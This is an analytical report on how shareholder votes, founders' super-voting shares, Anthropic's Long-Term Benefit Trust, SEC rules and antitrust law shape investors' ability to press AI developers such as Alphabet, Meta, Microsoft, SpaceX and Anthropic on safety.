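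The larger fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain this way. Votes on NLPC's training-data proposal at Microsoft suggest that some investors turned against AI proposals. It won 36% in December 2024 and 13.4% a year later, although the request was nearly the same. If turnout was similar, investors holding more than a billion shares stopped supporting it. Vanguard and State Street had already opposed it in 2024, so the lost votes must have come from other investors. That many votes could have shifted because a proxy advisor changed its recommendation or because a few very large investors changed their votes.

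Political pressure probably played a part. Raimonde connects the decline in support for climate proposals to the US backlash against investing on environmental and social grounds. The decline also began before the AI proposals of 2024. Open MIC found that nearly every repeated proposal at the big technology companies lost a little support in 2023. It attributed the losses to political pressure on investors and suspected that the companies were privately urging some of them to abstain.

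But investors have not turned against shareholder proposals in general. Average support across the US market rose to 27.9% in 2026, its highest in recent years, while the number of proposals fell (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). The increase may only reflect a larger share of governance proposals, which investors like much better. The human rights votes at Microsoft are stronger evidence that political pressure has limits, since many fund managers supported those proposals despite strong political reasons to avoid the subject.

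Another explanation, from Glass Lewis, is that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. This fits the Microsoft votes, because the company's own review had confirmed that the Israeli military stored surveillance data on its cloud. It also fits the low support for Alphabet's audit committee proposal, which would have changed how the board works but did not show that the board's oversight had failed.

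Prescriptive wording alone explains less of the low support, since the water proposal at Alphabet asked only for a report and still won just 1.5%. Trust in the board seems to matter more, at least where the company already publishes a lot. Alphabet's board cited existing disclosures in its replies to proposals on privacy, oversight, misinformation and training data, and index managers often give the same reason for voting against AI proposals. Companies have also published more about AI each year, which may explain some of the fall in support as well as its low level.

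The proposals come from groups with opposed politics, which also lowers average support. Conservative groups filed four of the ten shareholder proposals at Alphabet in 2026. Those on viewpoint diversity and content moderation won about 0.2% each, and the water proposal won 1.5%. NLPC's proposal won more support than every AI proposal from the left. Investors therefore seem to care more about what a proposal requests than who files it. This might help a safety proposal, because people on both sides of US politics worry about dangerous AI.

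Founders' votes keep support low at Alphabet and Meta. The emissions proposal won 18.4% at Amazon and only 7.3% at Alphabet, but it won about 23% of the Alphabet votes not held by the founders, so outside investors may have supported it equally at both companies. The founders already had their extra votes in 2024, so those votes can explain the fall in support since then only if a larger share of the proposals went to founder-controlled companies. In 2026, eight of the ten proposals in the table were at Alphabet or Meta. A campaigner who wants a high vote on AI safety would do better to file at Amazon or Microsoft.

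## Founder control and unequal voting rights

Alphabet's two founders can together defeat any shareholder proposal, even if every other investor votes for it. Mark Zuckerberg can do the same at Meta, Elon Musk at SpaceX and a group of seven founders at Anthropic. Their power comes from unequal voting rights, which give some shares more votes than others. This lets founders sell most of a company to the public and still choose its board.

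### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's shares, each with k votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote. The founder has a majority if ks is greater than 1 − s, which means

s > 1 ÷ (k + 1).

With ten votes per special share, the founder needs just over an eleventh of the company, or 9.1%. With twenty votes, 4.8% is enough.

Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. They make up 45% of Alphabet's shares, so a holder of its ten-vote shares needs 0.55 ÷ 11 = 5% of the company to have half the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52.7% of the votes with ten-vote shares that amount to about 6% of the company, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. Alphabet pays its employees in non-voting shares, which reduces the founders' percentage ownership but not their voting power.

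A founder without a majority of the votes can still make a proposal much harder to pass. If the founder casts a fraction c of all the votes against it, the proposal needs 0.5 ÷ (1 − c) of the other votes to pass.

| Founder's share of the votes cast | Outside support needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 45% | 91% |
| 50% or more | Impossible |

The formula uses votes cast, so low turnout among other shareholders helps the founder. If the other shareholders voted at the same 69% rate as Alphabet's ordinary voting shares in 2026, a founder who held 41% of a company's votes and used them all would cast half of the votes counted.

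### Alphabet's 2026 vote without the founders

Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on each proposal at Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, according to the company's Form 8-K. The proxy statement shows that the ten-vote Class B shares carried 8.358 billion votes. If Class B holders used all of them, other shareholders cast 4.013 billion, or 32.4% of the total. A proposal that the Class B holders opposed could therefore have won at most 32.4%.

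The analysis of the filings estimates how outside investors voted by assuming that Class B holders voted all their shares as the board recommended. The proposal about AI training data received 1,511 million votes in favour. If none of them came from Class B shares, it had the support of 1,511 million of the 4,013 million outside votes, or about 38%. For items that the board supported, the method subtracts the Class B votes from the votes in favour.

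| Item | Official support | Estimated outside support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 96% |
| Report on AI training data | 12.2% | 38% |
| Assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Executive pay | 80.8% | 41% |
| Re-election of John Hennessy | 85.0% | 54% |

The assumption may be wrong, because directors and executives hold only 92.2% of the Class B shares. The other holders have about 652 million votes, and nobody outside Alphabet knows how they used them. Support for the training-data proposal among the ordinary shares was 21% if those holders all backed it, and 32% if none of them voted.

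The result on one vote per share holds under this test, because support among the ordinary shares would still have been about 80%. The result on pay doesn't hold, because if the other Class B holders all opposed the pay package, 57% of the ordinary votes were in favour of it. It therefore isn't certain that most outside investors objected.

None of the AI proposals would have passed even if the founders' votes had been excluded. On the most generous estimate, the most popular one won well under half of the outside vote. So far the founders have used their votes to keep control of the company, but have not needed them to defeat an AI proposal.

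Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, so neither founder has a majority alone. If Brin backed a proposal and the other Class B holders opposed it, the proposal would need about 65% of the outside vote, which is difficult but possible. In 2026, every AI proposal received fewer votes than either founder holds, so neither can have voted all his shares for one. Persuading one founder might still help a campaigner at Alphabet more than winning over several more pension funds.

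Outside investors have asked Alphabet for equal votes for years, but the official result has barely changed. The proposal won 30.7% in 2023, by the totals in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), then 30.6% in 2025 and 31.1% in 2026, and its share can hardly rise further. The proposal's text, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, would give the board seven years, or another period it could justify, to phase out the extra votes. The filers also say that insiders' votes allowed the company to create its non-voting shares over other shareholders' opposition.

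### Meta and SpaceX

Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga, so the other shareholders can't outvote him and he doesn't need a co-founder's agreement. If all the other shareholders voted, a proposal he opposed could win at most about 40% of the votes cast. If their turnout matched that of outside shareholders at Alphabet, the maximum would be about 31%.

The training-data proposal at Meta won 10.2% in 2026, or between a quarter and a third of the outside vote. A similar proposal at Microsoft won only 13.4% in December 2025. Investors may distrust boards that answer to a founder, or they may find it easier to cast a protest vote when the proposal can't pass. If the second explanation is right, the recalculated results overstate how many investors would support a proposal that could pass.

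Musk's control of SpaceX is even stronger. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of US pension funds and other asset owners, wrote to Musk and his board on 9 June 2026, shortly before the company went public. Its letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), put his voting power at 85.1% before the offering and mentioned an increase to 88.4%. SpaceX's filing did not give his share of the votes after the offering, and selling new one-vote shares would by itself have reduced it. On either figure, other shareholders together have less than 15% of the votes.

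SpaceX also added a protection that does not depend on how many shares Musk keeps. The holders of its ten-vote Class B shares, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Whoever held the last one could therefore still choose most of the board, whereas Alphabet's founders would lose their voting majority if they sold enough of their special shares.

Musk is SpaceX's chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer, and only the Class B holders can remove him from those roles. SpaceX also plans to use Nasdaq's exemptions for controlled companies, which don't need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for nominations and pay. If Musk wanted to release a risky version of Grok, shareholders couldn't stop him, and few directors might be willing to try. SpaceX has also made it much harder for shareholders to file proposals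 or sue.

### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by seven founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the vote on general matters and no claim on profits. The founders keep that percentage of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues.

The founders own little of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With ten-vote shares, the seven founders would have needed to own at least 9.1% between them to keep control, whereas the Class F share means they could keep it even after giving away nearly all their shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that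 each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares.

Four of the seven founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. If they can't form a majority, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes. Outside investors could therefore decide a vote at Anthropic, but only when the founders are divided. (The founders own Class A shares as well, so they would still have some influence on the result.)

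The Class F share lapses if the group has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, adds that the founders can name ranked successors and keep the names confidential. Investors may not know who would help cast the deciding vote if a founder left.

The founders cannot choose the whole board. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors through its own Class T share, and shareholders elect the other three in the general vote. The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think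 tank.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace directors, but they don't approve each model release. If a director in one of these four seats ignored a serious warning about a model, the trust could refuse to keep that director, but shareholders could not, because the seats are not part of the general vote.

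Non-founder employees receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that employees would break ties on some issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's independence depends partly on whether employees would side with it against the founders.

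The fifth class, N, has the same claim on profits as Class A but normally no vote. Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic in Class N shares, and Google holds 13.4%. Index funds own large stakes in both companies and so own part of Anthropic indirectly, but they can't influence Anthropic by persuading Amazon or Google to vote these shares. Microsoft, Nvidia and other suppliers also bought Class N shares. These suppliers have contractual rights, for instance over when Anthropic can draw on financing, but Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that the suppliers have used them to pressure the company.

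The Big Three have very few votes at Anthropic. The company sold 1,127 million Class A shares in its IPO (Anthropic, 2026). If the three managers bought a fifth of them, they got roughly 1% of the votes on general matters. In its S-1, Anthropic calls the arrangement a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and warns investors that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect any result, "regardless of how they vote".

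### How Microsoft and Amazon differ

Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, and neither has a controlling shareholder. If a founder cast 10% of the votes at Amazon, the proportion of other shareholders' votes needed to defeat him would rise only from 50% to 56%.

| Company | Controller | Share of all votes | When control ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | None | – | – |
| Amazon | None | – | – |
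| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | 52.7% | No date; a Class B share loses its extra votes when sold |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 60% | No date |
| SpaceX | Musk | 85.1% before the IPO | No date; Class B holders elect 51% of directors until no Class B shares remain |
| Anthropic | Seven founders together | 50.1% | When fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |

At Microsoft, a few large asset managers could have passed the 2024 training-data proposal by changing their votes. They could also vote with other investors to remove a director, if the board accepted the director's resignation.

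Having no controlling shareholder may make Microsoft more willing to deal with its shareholders. In September 2026 it agreed to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027, while SpaceX, which doesn't need public shareholders' votes, restricted proposals before it had any public shareholders. But the two companies differ in many other ways. Amazon has no controlling shareholder either, yet it tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026.

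### The dispute over founder control

CII, whose members' funds have about $5.2 trillion in assets, has argued for one vote per share since 1985, when it adopted this as its first policy. It objects that under unequal voting rights, investors supply the money and bear the losses but cannot hold anyone to account. In the letter to SpaceX, CII accepts that founder-led companies can create substantial value, but it argues that unequal voting rights tend to entrench managers and reduce a company's value over time. If a company insists on extra votes for some shares, CII wants them to expire within seven years of its IPO, unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

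The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that a founder's control should end on a fixed date unless the other shareholders vote to keep it. A founder may be the best person to run a company when it goes public, they say, but this advantage tends to fade as the founder ages and the market changes. Meanwhile, the founder often sells shares and so bears less of the cost of bad decisions. If a mistake costs the company $1 billion, a founder who owns half of it loses $500 million, while one who has sold down to 6% loses $60 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel want a fixed date because the founder has no good reason to give up control voluntarily.

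Defenders of founder control say it lets founders pursue projects that take many years to pay off. Alphabet's board told shareholders in 2026 that its share structure gives the company strategic flexibility. Alphabet's experimental businesses, which it calls Other Bets, lost $7.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $1.5 billion, after losing $4.4 billion the year before. Investors who wanted higher profits might have closed some of these businesses. An AI developer's safety research also costs money long before anyone can show that it prevented an accident.

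Founders don't always need extra votes to put long-term plans ahead of short-term profit, however. Amazon's shareholders had one vote per share and still accepted years of low profit while the company expanded. All the large listed developers now spend enormous sums on data centres, with or without a controlling shareholder. Investors seem willing to wait for profits they expect, but they may be less patient with safety measures that might never earn anything.

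The evidence on returns favours founder control, at least in the early years. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's data on technology companies that went public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

This does not show that extra votes caused the difference. Founders can demand extra votes most easily when investors are already competing to buy their shares, so the companies with unequal votes may have been more promising. Ritter's three-year period also falls within the seven years that CII would allow, so someone can accept that founder control helps a young company and still want it to end later.

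Investors seem to be losing bargaining power. In 2025, 41% of US IPOs had unequal voting rights, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology IPOs, 15 of 31 had them. Funds that object to unequal voting rights usually want to own the companies too, and founders know that most of these funds will buy the shares anyway.

### Does founder control make a developer more careful?

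Most of the debate about founder control is over whether it benefits shareholders. Its effect on safety depends more on what the founder would do with that control, and on what outside investors would do if they had it instead.

A controller who takes AI risks seriously can adopt measures that investors would reject. In the earlier example, diversified investors would reject a measure that cost $40 billion and was worth $60 billion to society, because it was worth only $6 billion to them. A founder with a majority of the votes could adopt it anyway, especially at Anthropic, whose legal form requires directors to weigh shareholders' returns against the public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct.

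The founders of Anthropic also have unusually little money at stake relative to their power. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the IPO price, and would have about $4 billion left after giving away 80%. A safety measure that cost Anthropic 1% of its value, or about $14 billion, would then cost a founder $40 million, a small loss for someone who believes in the measure. But an accident that halved the company's value would still leave the founder with $2 billion, so fear of financial loss provides little protection if the founder does not believe in the measure.

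Founder control makes safety depend much more on the judgement of a few people. Investors can't easily tell which founders will be careful, and one who is careful now may become less so under pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does the same. The founders' votes protect them from being outvoted, but the company can still lose customers to OpenAI and still has to raise money for computing.

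A reckless controller can add more risk than a careful one can remove. Suppose, for illustration, that six developers each contribute half a percentage point to a 3% chance of a catastrophic accident. A careful controller who halves the risk at one developer removes a quarter of a point, and even a perfect one can remove only half a point. A reckless controller who triples the risk at another adds a full point. Together, the careful and reckless controllers raise the total from 3% to 3.75%. A check that restrained both might make the world safer, even though it would sometimes stop the careful one from reducing risk further.

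But index funds and their allies provide little check at the moment. They have not had a vote on testing or dangerous capabilities at any of these companies, and BlackRock and Vanguard oppose nearly every AI proposal they do vote on. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, yet its shareholders have not used their power to demand more careful releases. Giving Alphabet's outside investors equal votes would probably leave its safety decisions unchanged. It might even shift them slightly towards speed, if investors cared more about losing customers than about a small chance of disaster.

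Equal votes would matter more after a serious accident. If investigators found that a developer's chief executive had ignored a clear warning from its own testers, Microsoft's shareholders could refuse to re-elect the directors who kept that person in the job, while SpaceX's would have to wait for Musk to change his mind or hope that regulators stepped in. The prospect of losing their seats could also make directors at a company without a controlling shareholder somewhat more careful before an accident, though nobody can observe how strong this effect is.

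Anthropic's trust is meant to provide this kind of check without relying on investors. Its trustees have no shares to protect, so they can remove directors for recklessness even when it was profitable. In principle, this suits the problem better than a vote of diversified shareholders. Mowshowitz doubts it will work this way because he sees the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees who are experts in health, foreign policy or finance may be quicker to notice a conflict of interest than a weak test for dangerous capabilities. They could hire people who understand the tests, but they would still have to be willing to overrule directors they chose themselves.

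### What investors could do about it

Alphabet could report its voting results by share class at almost no cost and without changing anyone's voting rights. The results would show whether outside support for the training-data proposal was closer to 21% or 38%. The difference matters because Glass Lewis generally expects a board to respond once support passes 30%. The founders would not have to act on the results, but the board could no longer present 12% as the level of support among ordinary investors.

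Investors can also vote against directors. Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's governance committee, received the lowest support of any director in 2026, with 85% in the official count and an estimated 54% among outside investors. He would have kept his seat even if every outside investor had opposed him, because the Class B votes alone would have given him 68%.

A vote against a director has more force at a company without a controller, so if a SpaceX director also sat on the board of such a company, investors could oppose that director there. CII keeps a list of directors who approved unequal voting rights before an IPO, partly for members considering votes against them. People who value several board seats might then think harder before agreeing to permanent founder control. This would have little effect on someone like Musk, whose other positions don't depend on investors' goodwill in the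 same way.

Expiry dates on special voting rights would go further, but founders have to agree to them. The best time to bargain is before the IPO, when the company still wants investors' money, and SpaceX and Anthropic have both passed that point. A seven-year limit would have ended the special votes at Google in 2011 and at Meta in 2019, and would end them at SpaceX in 2033. That may be soon enough for a pension fund worried about long-run returns, but developers will make many of the decisions that concern AI safety campaigners well before then.

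Index providers, the companies that compile the lists index funds follow, could put pressure on founders earlier by setting conditions for inclusion. After Snap sold shares without votes in 2017, S&P Dow Jones barred new companies with several share classes from the S&P 500 but let existing members such as Alphabet and Facebook stay. FTSE Russell began to require that public shareholders hold more than 5% of a company's votes. MSCI considered giving less weight to companies with unequal votes, but decided against it in 2018 and offered interested investors a separate index. S&P dropped its ban in 2023.

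SpaceX's share structure did not keep it out of MSCI's indexes in 2026. The shares SpaceX sold carried less than 5% of the votes, so a strictly applied 5% minimum for public votes would have been an obstacle at first.

Excluding such companies hurts index providers and their customers. A fund that promises to track the market looks odd without one of its largest companies, and savers would have missed the high early returns that Ritter found. Founders might also accept a slightly lower share price to keep control, particularly if other investors are eager to buy. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies alongside its IPO, and none of those shares carries a general vote.

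Exclusion also does little to protect a universal owner from an AI accident. A fund barred from buying SpaceX would still own the banks, hospitals and utilities that a dangerous model could damage, and it would have no vote at SpaceX.

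## What the law lets investors ask for

US law lets an index manager vote for an AI safety proposal or against a director who neglected safety. Most of the legal limits apply before the vote. They affect what a large investor can say to a developer in private, whether it can ask competing developers for the same thing, and whether a safety proposal gets onto the ballot.

### How much pressure a passive investor can apply

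An investor that owns more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must report the stake to the SEC. The standard form, Schedule 13D, requires the investor to explain its plans for the company and list its recent trades. The investor must also report any important change within two business days. Most institutions file the much shorter Schedule 13G instead. To qualify, they certify that their holding has neither the purpose nor the effect of changing or influencing control of the company.

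Founders don't have to certify this. BCLP's *Shareholder engagement by investors can trigger requirement to convert* explains that people who already held more than 5% when a company went public can use the short form whatever their purpose. Musk can therefore use it even though he controls SpaceX, but BlackRock could lose the right to use it if it pressed Microsoft too hard.

In February 2025 the SEC's staff issued new guidance on how hard an investor can press a company's managers and still be eligible to file on Schedule 13G. *New CDI Jeopardizes 13G Eligibility for Investors “Influencing” Through Director Votes* (Dunshee, 2025) reproduces the guidance in full. An investor can tell managers what it thinks about a topic and how that may affect its votes. It may lose its eligibility if it "exerts pressure on management to implement specific measures". In the staff's main example, an investor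 recommends a change, such as a specific action on a social policy, and explicitly or implicitly makes its support for a director depend on that change.

An index manager can therefore safely tell a developer that it cares about safety testing and that it considers a board's oversight of testing when it votes.

"Disclose your tests" is probably safe too, because the manager attaches no consequence to the company's answer. But the same words could imply a threat if the manager has just reminded the board that it votes against directors at companies that disclose too little. Latham & Watkins' *Shareholder Engagement Practices Under New SEC Guidance on Schedule 13G Eligibility* takes a broad view of what can create an implicit condition, including an investor's actions as well as its statements.

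"Test before release or we vote against your directors" is almost identical to the SEC staff's example. An investor can legally say this if it is willing to file Schedule 13D. A manager can also vote against the directors without warning them. So the guidance discourages the warning more than the vote, even though only the warning gives the company a chance to test the model before releasing it.

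An index manager such as BlackRock could in theory file Schedule 13D and become an active investor at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft while staying passive everywhere else. The legal fees would be small, but it would have to update each filing whenever its stake changed by 1% of the share class, which is awkward for funds that trade whenever savers add or withdraw money. Declaring that it wants to influence several competing developers would also give evidence to anyone who might sue it under antitrust law.

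BlackRock and Vanguard stopped meeting companies within days of the SEC staff guidance, and resumed once they had decided how to comply. Cooley (2025) describes the overall response as swift and widespread, partly because the guidance arrived in the middle of the voting season. BlackRock now states in its voting guidelines that it does not seek to influence control of companies, wording that closely fits the new test. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* (2025) predicted that companies would feel less pressure from large investors and learn less from talking to them, while smaller investors and proxy advisors might matter more.

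The staff has since revised its interpretations, so the exact limits may differ from those of 2025. On 2 September 2026 it updated the section on who can file Schedule 13G, according to the SEC's *Corporation Finance Interpretations Update* (2026). The SEC gives 17 November as the date of the latest change to the full set.

These limits matter least to investors with small stakes. Norges owns about 1% of Microsoft, so it could make the third statement without filing either form. The Big Three probably have the same freedom at SpaceX and Anthropic, where their holdings seem to be below 5%, but their votes there have almost no effect. Investors that agree to act together can count as a single holder, so a coalition whose members together own more than 5% would have to be careful about joint threats.

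### The coal case against the Big Three

In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in a federal court in Texas. Two more states joined later. The states alleged that the managers used their shares in competing coal producers to make the producers cut output, and that this raised the price of coal and electricity.

The theory depends on common ownership. Suppose coal companies together sell 100 million tonnes a year at $40 a tonne, and each tonne costs $30 to produce, so their combined profit is $1 billion. If they all cut output by 10% and the price rises to $45, their profit rises to $1.35 billion. A single producer would hesitate to cut, because its rivals would get the higher price and keep all their sales. An investor that owns part of every producer gains if they all cut together. According to the states, the three managers together held around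 30% of several large producers and pushed those producers towards such a cut by voting, talking to executives and joining climate alliances.

The states relied on two federal laws. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Clayton Act forbids buying shares when doing so may substantially lessen competition, even without an agreement between the competitors. It exempts investors who buy shares solely as an investment and don't use them to reduce competition. The Big Three's ordinary business depends on that exemption.

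In August 2025 the judge dismissed a few of the state-law claims but let most of the case continue. The Justice Department and the FTC had supported the states' main arguments. A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so he did not decide whether the managers had reduced anyone's output. There were also other reasons for coal production to fall, such as cheap natural gas and the closure of old power stations. Still, the ruling showed that an index manager can face years of litigation over votes and private conversations even without evidence that it ever controlled a company.

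Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied wrongdoing. Its promises, set out in the Missouri Attorney General's copy of the *Settlement Agreement* (2026), matter more than the payment, which is trivial for a firm that manages trillions of dollars. For about five years, Vanguard will not try to direct the strategy or operations of US companies held by its US funds. It will not submit shareholder proposals, nominate directors, ask other shareholders for their votes or pressure companies by threatening to sell their shares. It also agreed to leave PRI, the responsible-investment network, and to avoid organisations that advocate emissions or output targets.

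Vanguard must begin each meeting with a notice that its funds have "no intent to influence company strategy or operations", that nothing in the conversation makes its support for a director conditional on the company's actions, and that it can't discuss how it intends to vote. These terms rule out the third statement to a developer, and they would still bind Vanguard if the SEC relaxed its guidance.

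The agreement still lets Vanguard talk and vote on governance, including how a board oversees risks and whether the company discloses material risks as the SEC requires. Vanguard could therefore ask Microsoft's board who reviews the results of dangerous-capability tests. It is less clear whether Vanguard could ask Microsoft to publish those results, because the SEC doesn't specifically require companies to do so. Vanguard would have to argue that the results reveal a material risk to investors, or treat the request as a question about board oversight.

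The wording also makes it difficult for Vanguard to act as a universal owner. Vanguard must seek the best long-term returns for each fund's investors, and that duty alone might let a whole-market fund consider damage to its other holdings. But the clause on permitted topics covers governance that protects value "at the particular company in question". Vanguard can safely argue that a reckless release would hurt Microsoft, but it can't rely on this clause to argue that the release would hurt hospitals and banks in the same fund.

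BlackRock and State Street did not join the settlement, so they remain defendants. Both deny the claims. Vanguard agreed to give the states documents and up to three depositions for the case. A loss or a stricter settlement for BlackRock would restrict its stewardship further. A clear victory could make all three managers a little bolder, but Vanguard's promises would stand either way.

### Asking every developer to slow down

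If only one developer delays its models, customers can move to a less careful rival, so a universal owner has good reason to ask every developer to delay. But that request is also the most likely to break antitrust law.

Suppose BlackRock asked all four companies to wait six months before releasing their next models and opposed directors who refused. Much as in the coal case, a large shareholder in competing companies would be using its votes to make them supply less. A plaintiff could argue that customers had to pay more for older models because better ones arrived late. BlackRock could reply that the delay would cost its funds a lot of money, unlike a profitable cut in coal output. That would weaken the claim that it wanted higher profits, but liability under the Clayton Act depends on the effect on competition.

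BlackRock would face even more legal risk if it carried messages between the developers. Some may be willing to slow down only if others do, which is how Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's position. A shareholder that owns part of every company and meets all their executives seems well placed to arrange this. But if BlackRock told Microsoft that Alphabet would wait as long as Microsoft did, and both then waited, a court could find that the two competitors had made an agreement through BlackRock.

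A good motive would probably not make the arrangement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider a defence that competition itself was harmful, and said such arguments should be made to Congress. A fund manager who said racing to release AI models was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

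Asking each developer for better testing is much safer legally. For example, BlackRock could ask Microsoft to let outsiders test its models, giving reasons specific to Microsoft and leaving the release date to the company. It could then make a similar request to Alphabet, without telling either company what the other said. Both companies could still compete on price, quality and speed, and better testing may improve their products. Courts have long accepted industry safety standards, provided that competitors don't use them to keep others out or to restrict output.

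The distinction blurs when a test takes a fixed time. Asking every developer to test each model for at least 90 days also means asking for a 90-day delay. A manager could reduce the risk by asking each company to meet a standard, such as showing that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon, and leaving the timing to the company. The standard might still delay a release, but a careful developer with good tests could finish sooner than its rivals.

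Developers and investors who wanted a coordinated pause could ask Congress for an exemption, or ask the Justice Department for a letter saying that it did not intend to challenge a particular plan. ISS had such a letter for 39 years before the department withdrew it. A letter also wouldn't stop states from suing, as they did in the coal case.

### Who can put a proposal on the ballot

Most AI campaigners own far too little of a developer to worry about Schedule 13D. They rely on Rule 14a-8, which was still in force in early December 2026. To use it, a shareholder must have held one of the following amounts continuously:

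| Value of shares | Minimum holding period |
| --- | --- |
| $2,000 | Three years |
| $15,000 | Two years |
| $25,000 | One year |

The required shareholdings are small, but the holding periods exclude investors in recently listed companies. Someone who bought shares at the IPO can't qualify to submit a proposal before June 2027 at SpaceX or November 2027 at Anthropic.

The rule also lets companies exclude proposals on subjects that shareholders have recently voted on, if support fell below a minimum share of the vote. That minimum depends on how often shareholders have voted on the subject in the past five years. At Alphabet in 2026, outside investors cast about 32.4% of the votes. Because the founders' votes also count, a proposal they opposed would have needed support from a large share of outside investors to qualify for another vote.

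| Earlier votes on the subject | Support needed at the latest vote | Outside support this takes at Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5% | 15% |
| Two | 15% | 46% |
| Three or more | 25% | 77% |

The training-data proposal won 12.2% at Alphabet in 2026, its second vote in two years. Alphabet could therefore leave it out of its proxy statement until 2030, even though an estimated 38% of the outside vote supported it. Meta could exclude its version, which won 10.2%, for the same reason. Even at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, support fell to 13.4% at the second vote. The human rights proposal there won 26.3%, well above the limit.

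A proposal on dangerous capabilities or the theft of model weights would be a new subject, so it would need only 5% at its first vote to be eligible to return to the ballot. But a badly drafted proposal that wins 3% could keep a better one on the same subject off the ballot for three years.

### The ordinary-business exclusion

Companies can also leave out proposals about their ordinary business. The SEC's staff has traditionally asked whether the subject is part of day-to-day management and whether the proposal micromanages the company, for example by setting methods or deadlines. A proposal can avoid exclusion if it concerns a major social policy issue, and since 2025 the staff has judged whether that issue is significant to the particular company.

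A request that Microsoft hold every model for six months before release would probably fail, since release dates are ordinary business and a fixed delay is prescriptive. A request for a report on how the board reviews dangerous test results has a better chance, because it leaves the decisions to the company and AI is important to Microsoft. In January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Apple use the ordinary business exclusion to omit a request for a report on its use of AI.

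Until recently, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal usually asked SEC staff for a "no-action" letter, which meant the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company went ahead. The letter didn't bind a court, but both sides generally accepted the result. The staff stopped answering most of these requests on 17 November 2025, citing a backlog after the government shutdown, according to Keel, May and colleagues in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. A company could still get a letter of no objection if it declared that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal, but the staff didn't assess that basis. The staff stopped issuing those letters on 14 August 2026. Companies must still file their reasons for excluding a proposal at least 80 days before they file their final voting materials.

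A shareholder who disputes a proposal's exclusion now has to sue, and six did in the 2026 season. A pension fund may be able to afford a lawsuit, but a small religious investor may not. Even so, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (2026) reports that companies as a whole excluded fewer proposals that season. Without a no-action letter, companies may have preferred an advisory vote they expected to win to a lawsuit they might lose.

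Amazon took that risk with seven proposals, none of which went to a vote. It had tried to exclude twelve in 2025, when SEC staff still reviewed such requests, so the staff's withdrawal did not lead Amazon to challenge more proposals. But the withdrawal meant that no SEC official assessed Amazon's reasons for excluding the seven. Campaigners who file a safety proposal at Amazon can expect to defend it without the staff's help.

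Atkins, the SEC's chairman, saw the season as evidence that companies and shareholders can settle these disputes themselves. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* quotes him saying the staff had removed "the training wheels from the shareholder proposal bicycle".

### The proposal to abolish Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to remove the rule. The public comment period ended on 20 November, and the commission could take a final vote before the 2027 season, according to *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of arguments for opponents of the change. James McRitchie is also the shareholder who sued Zuckerberg over directors' duties to diversified investors.

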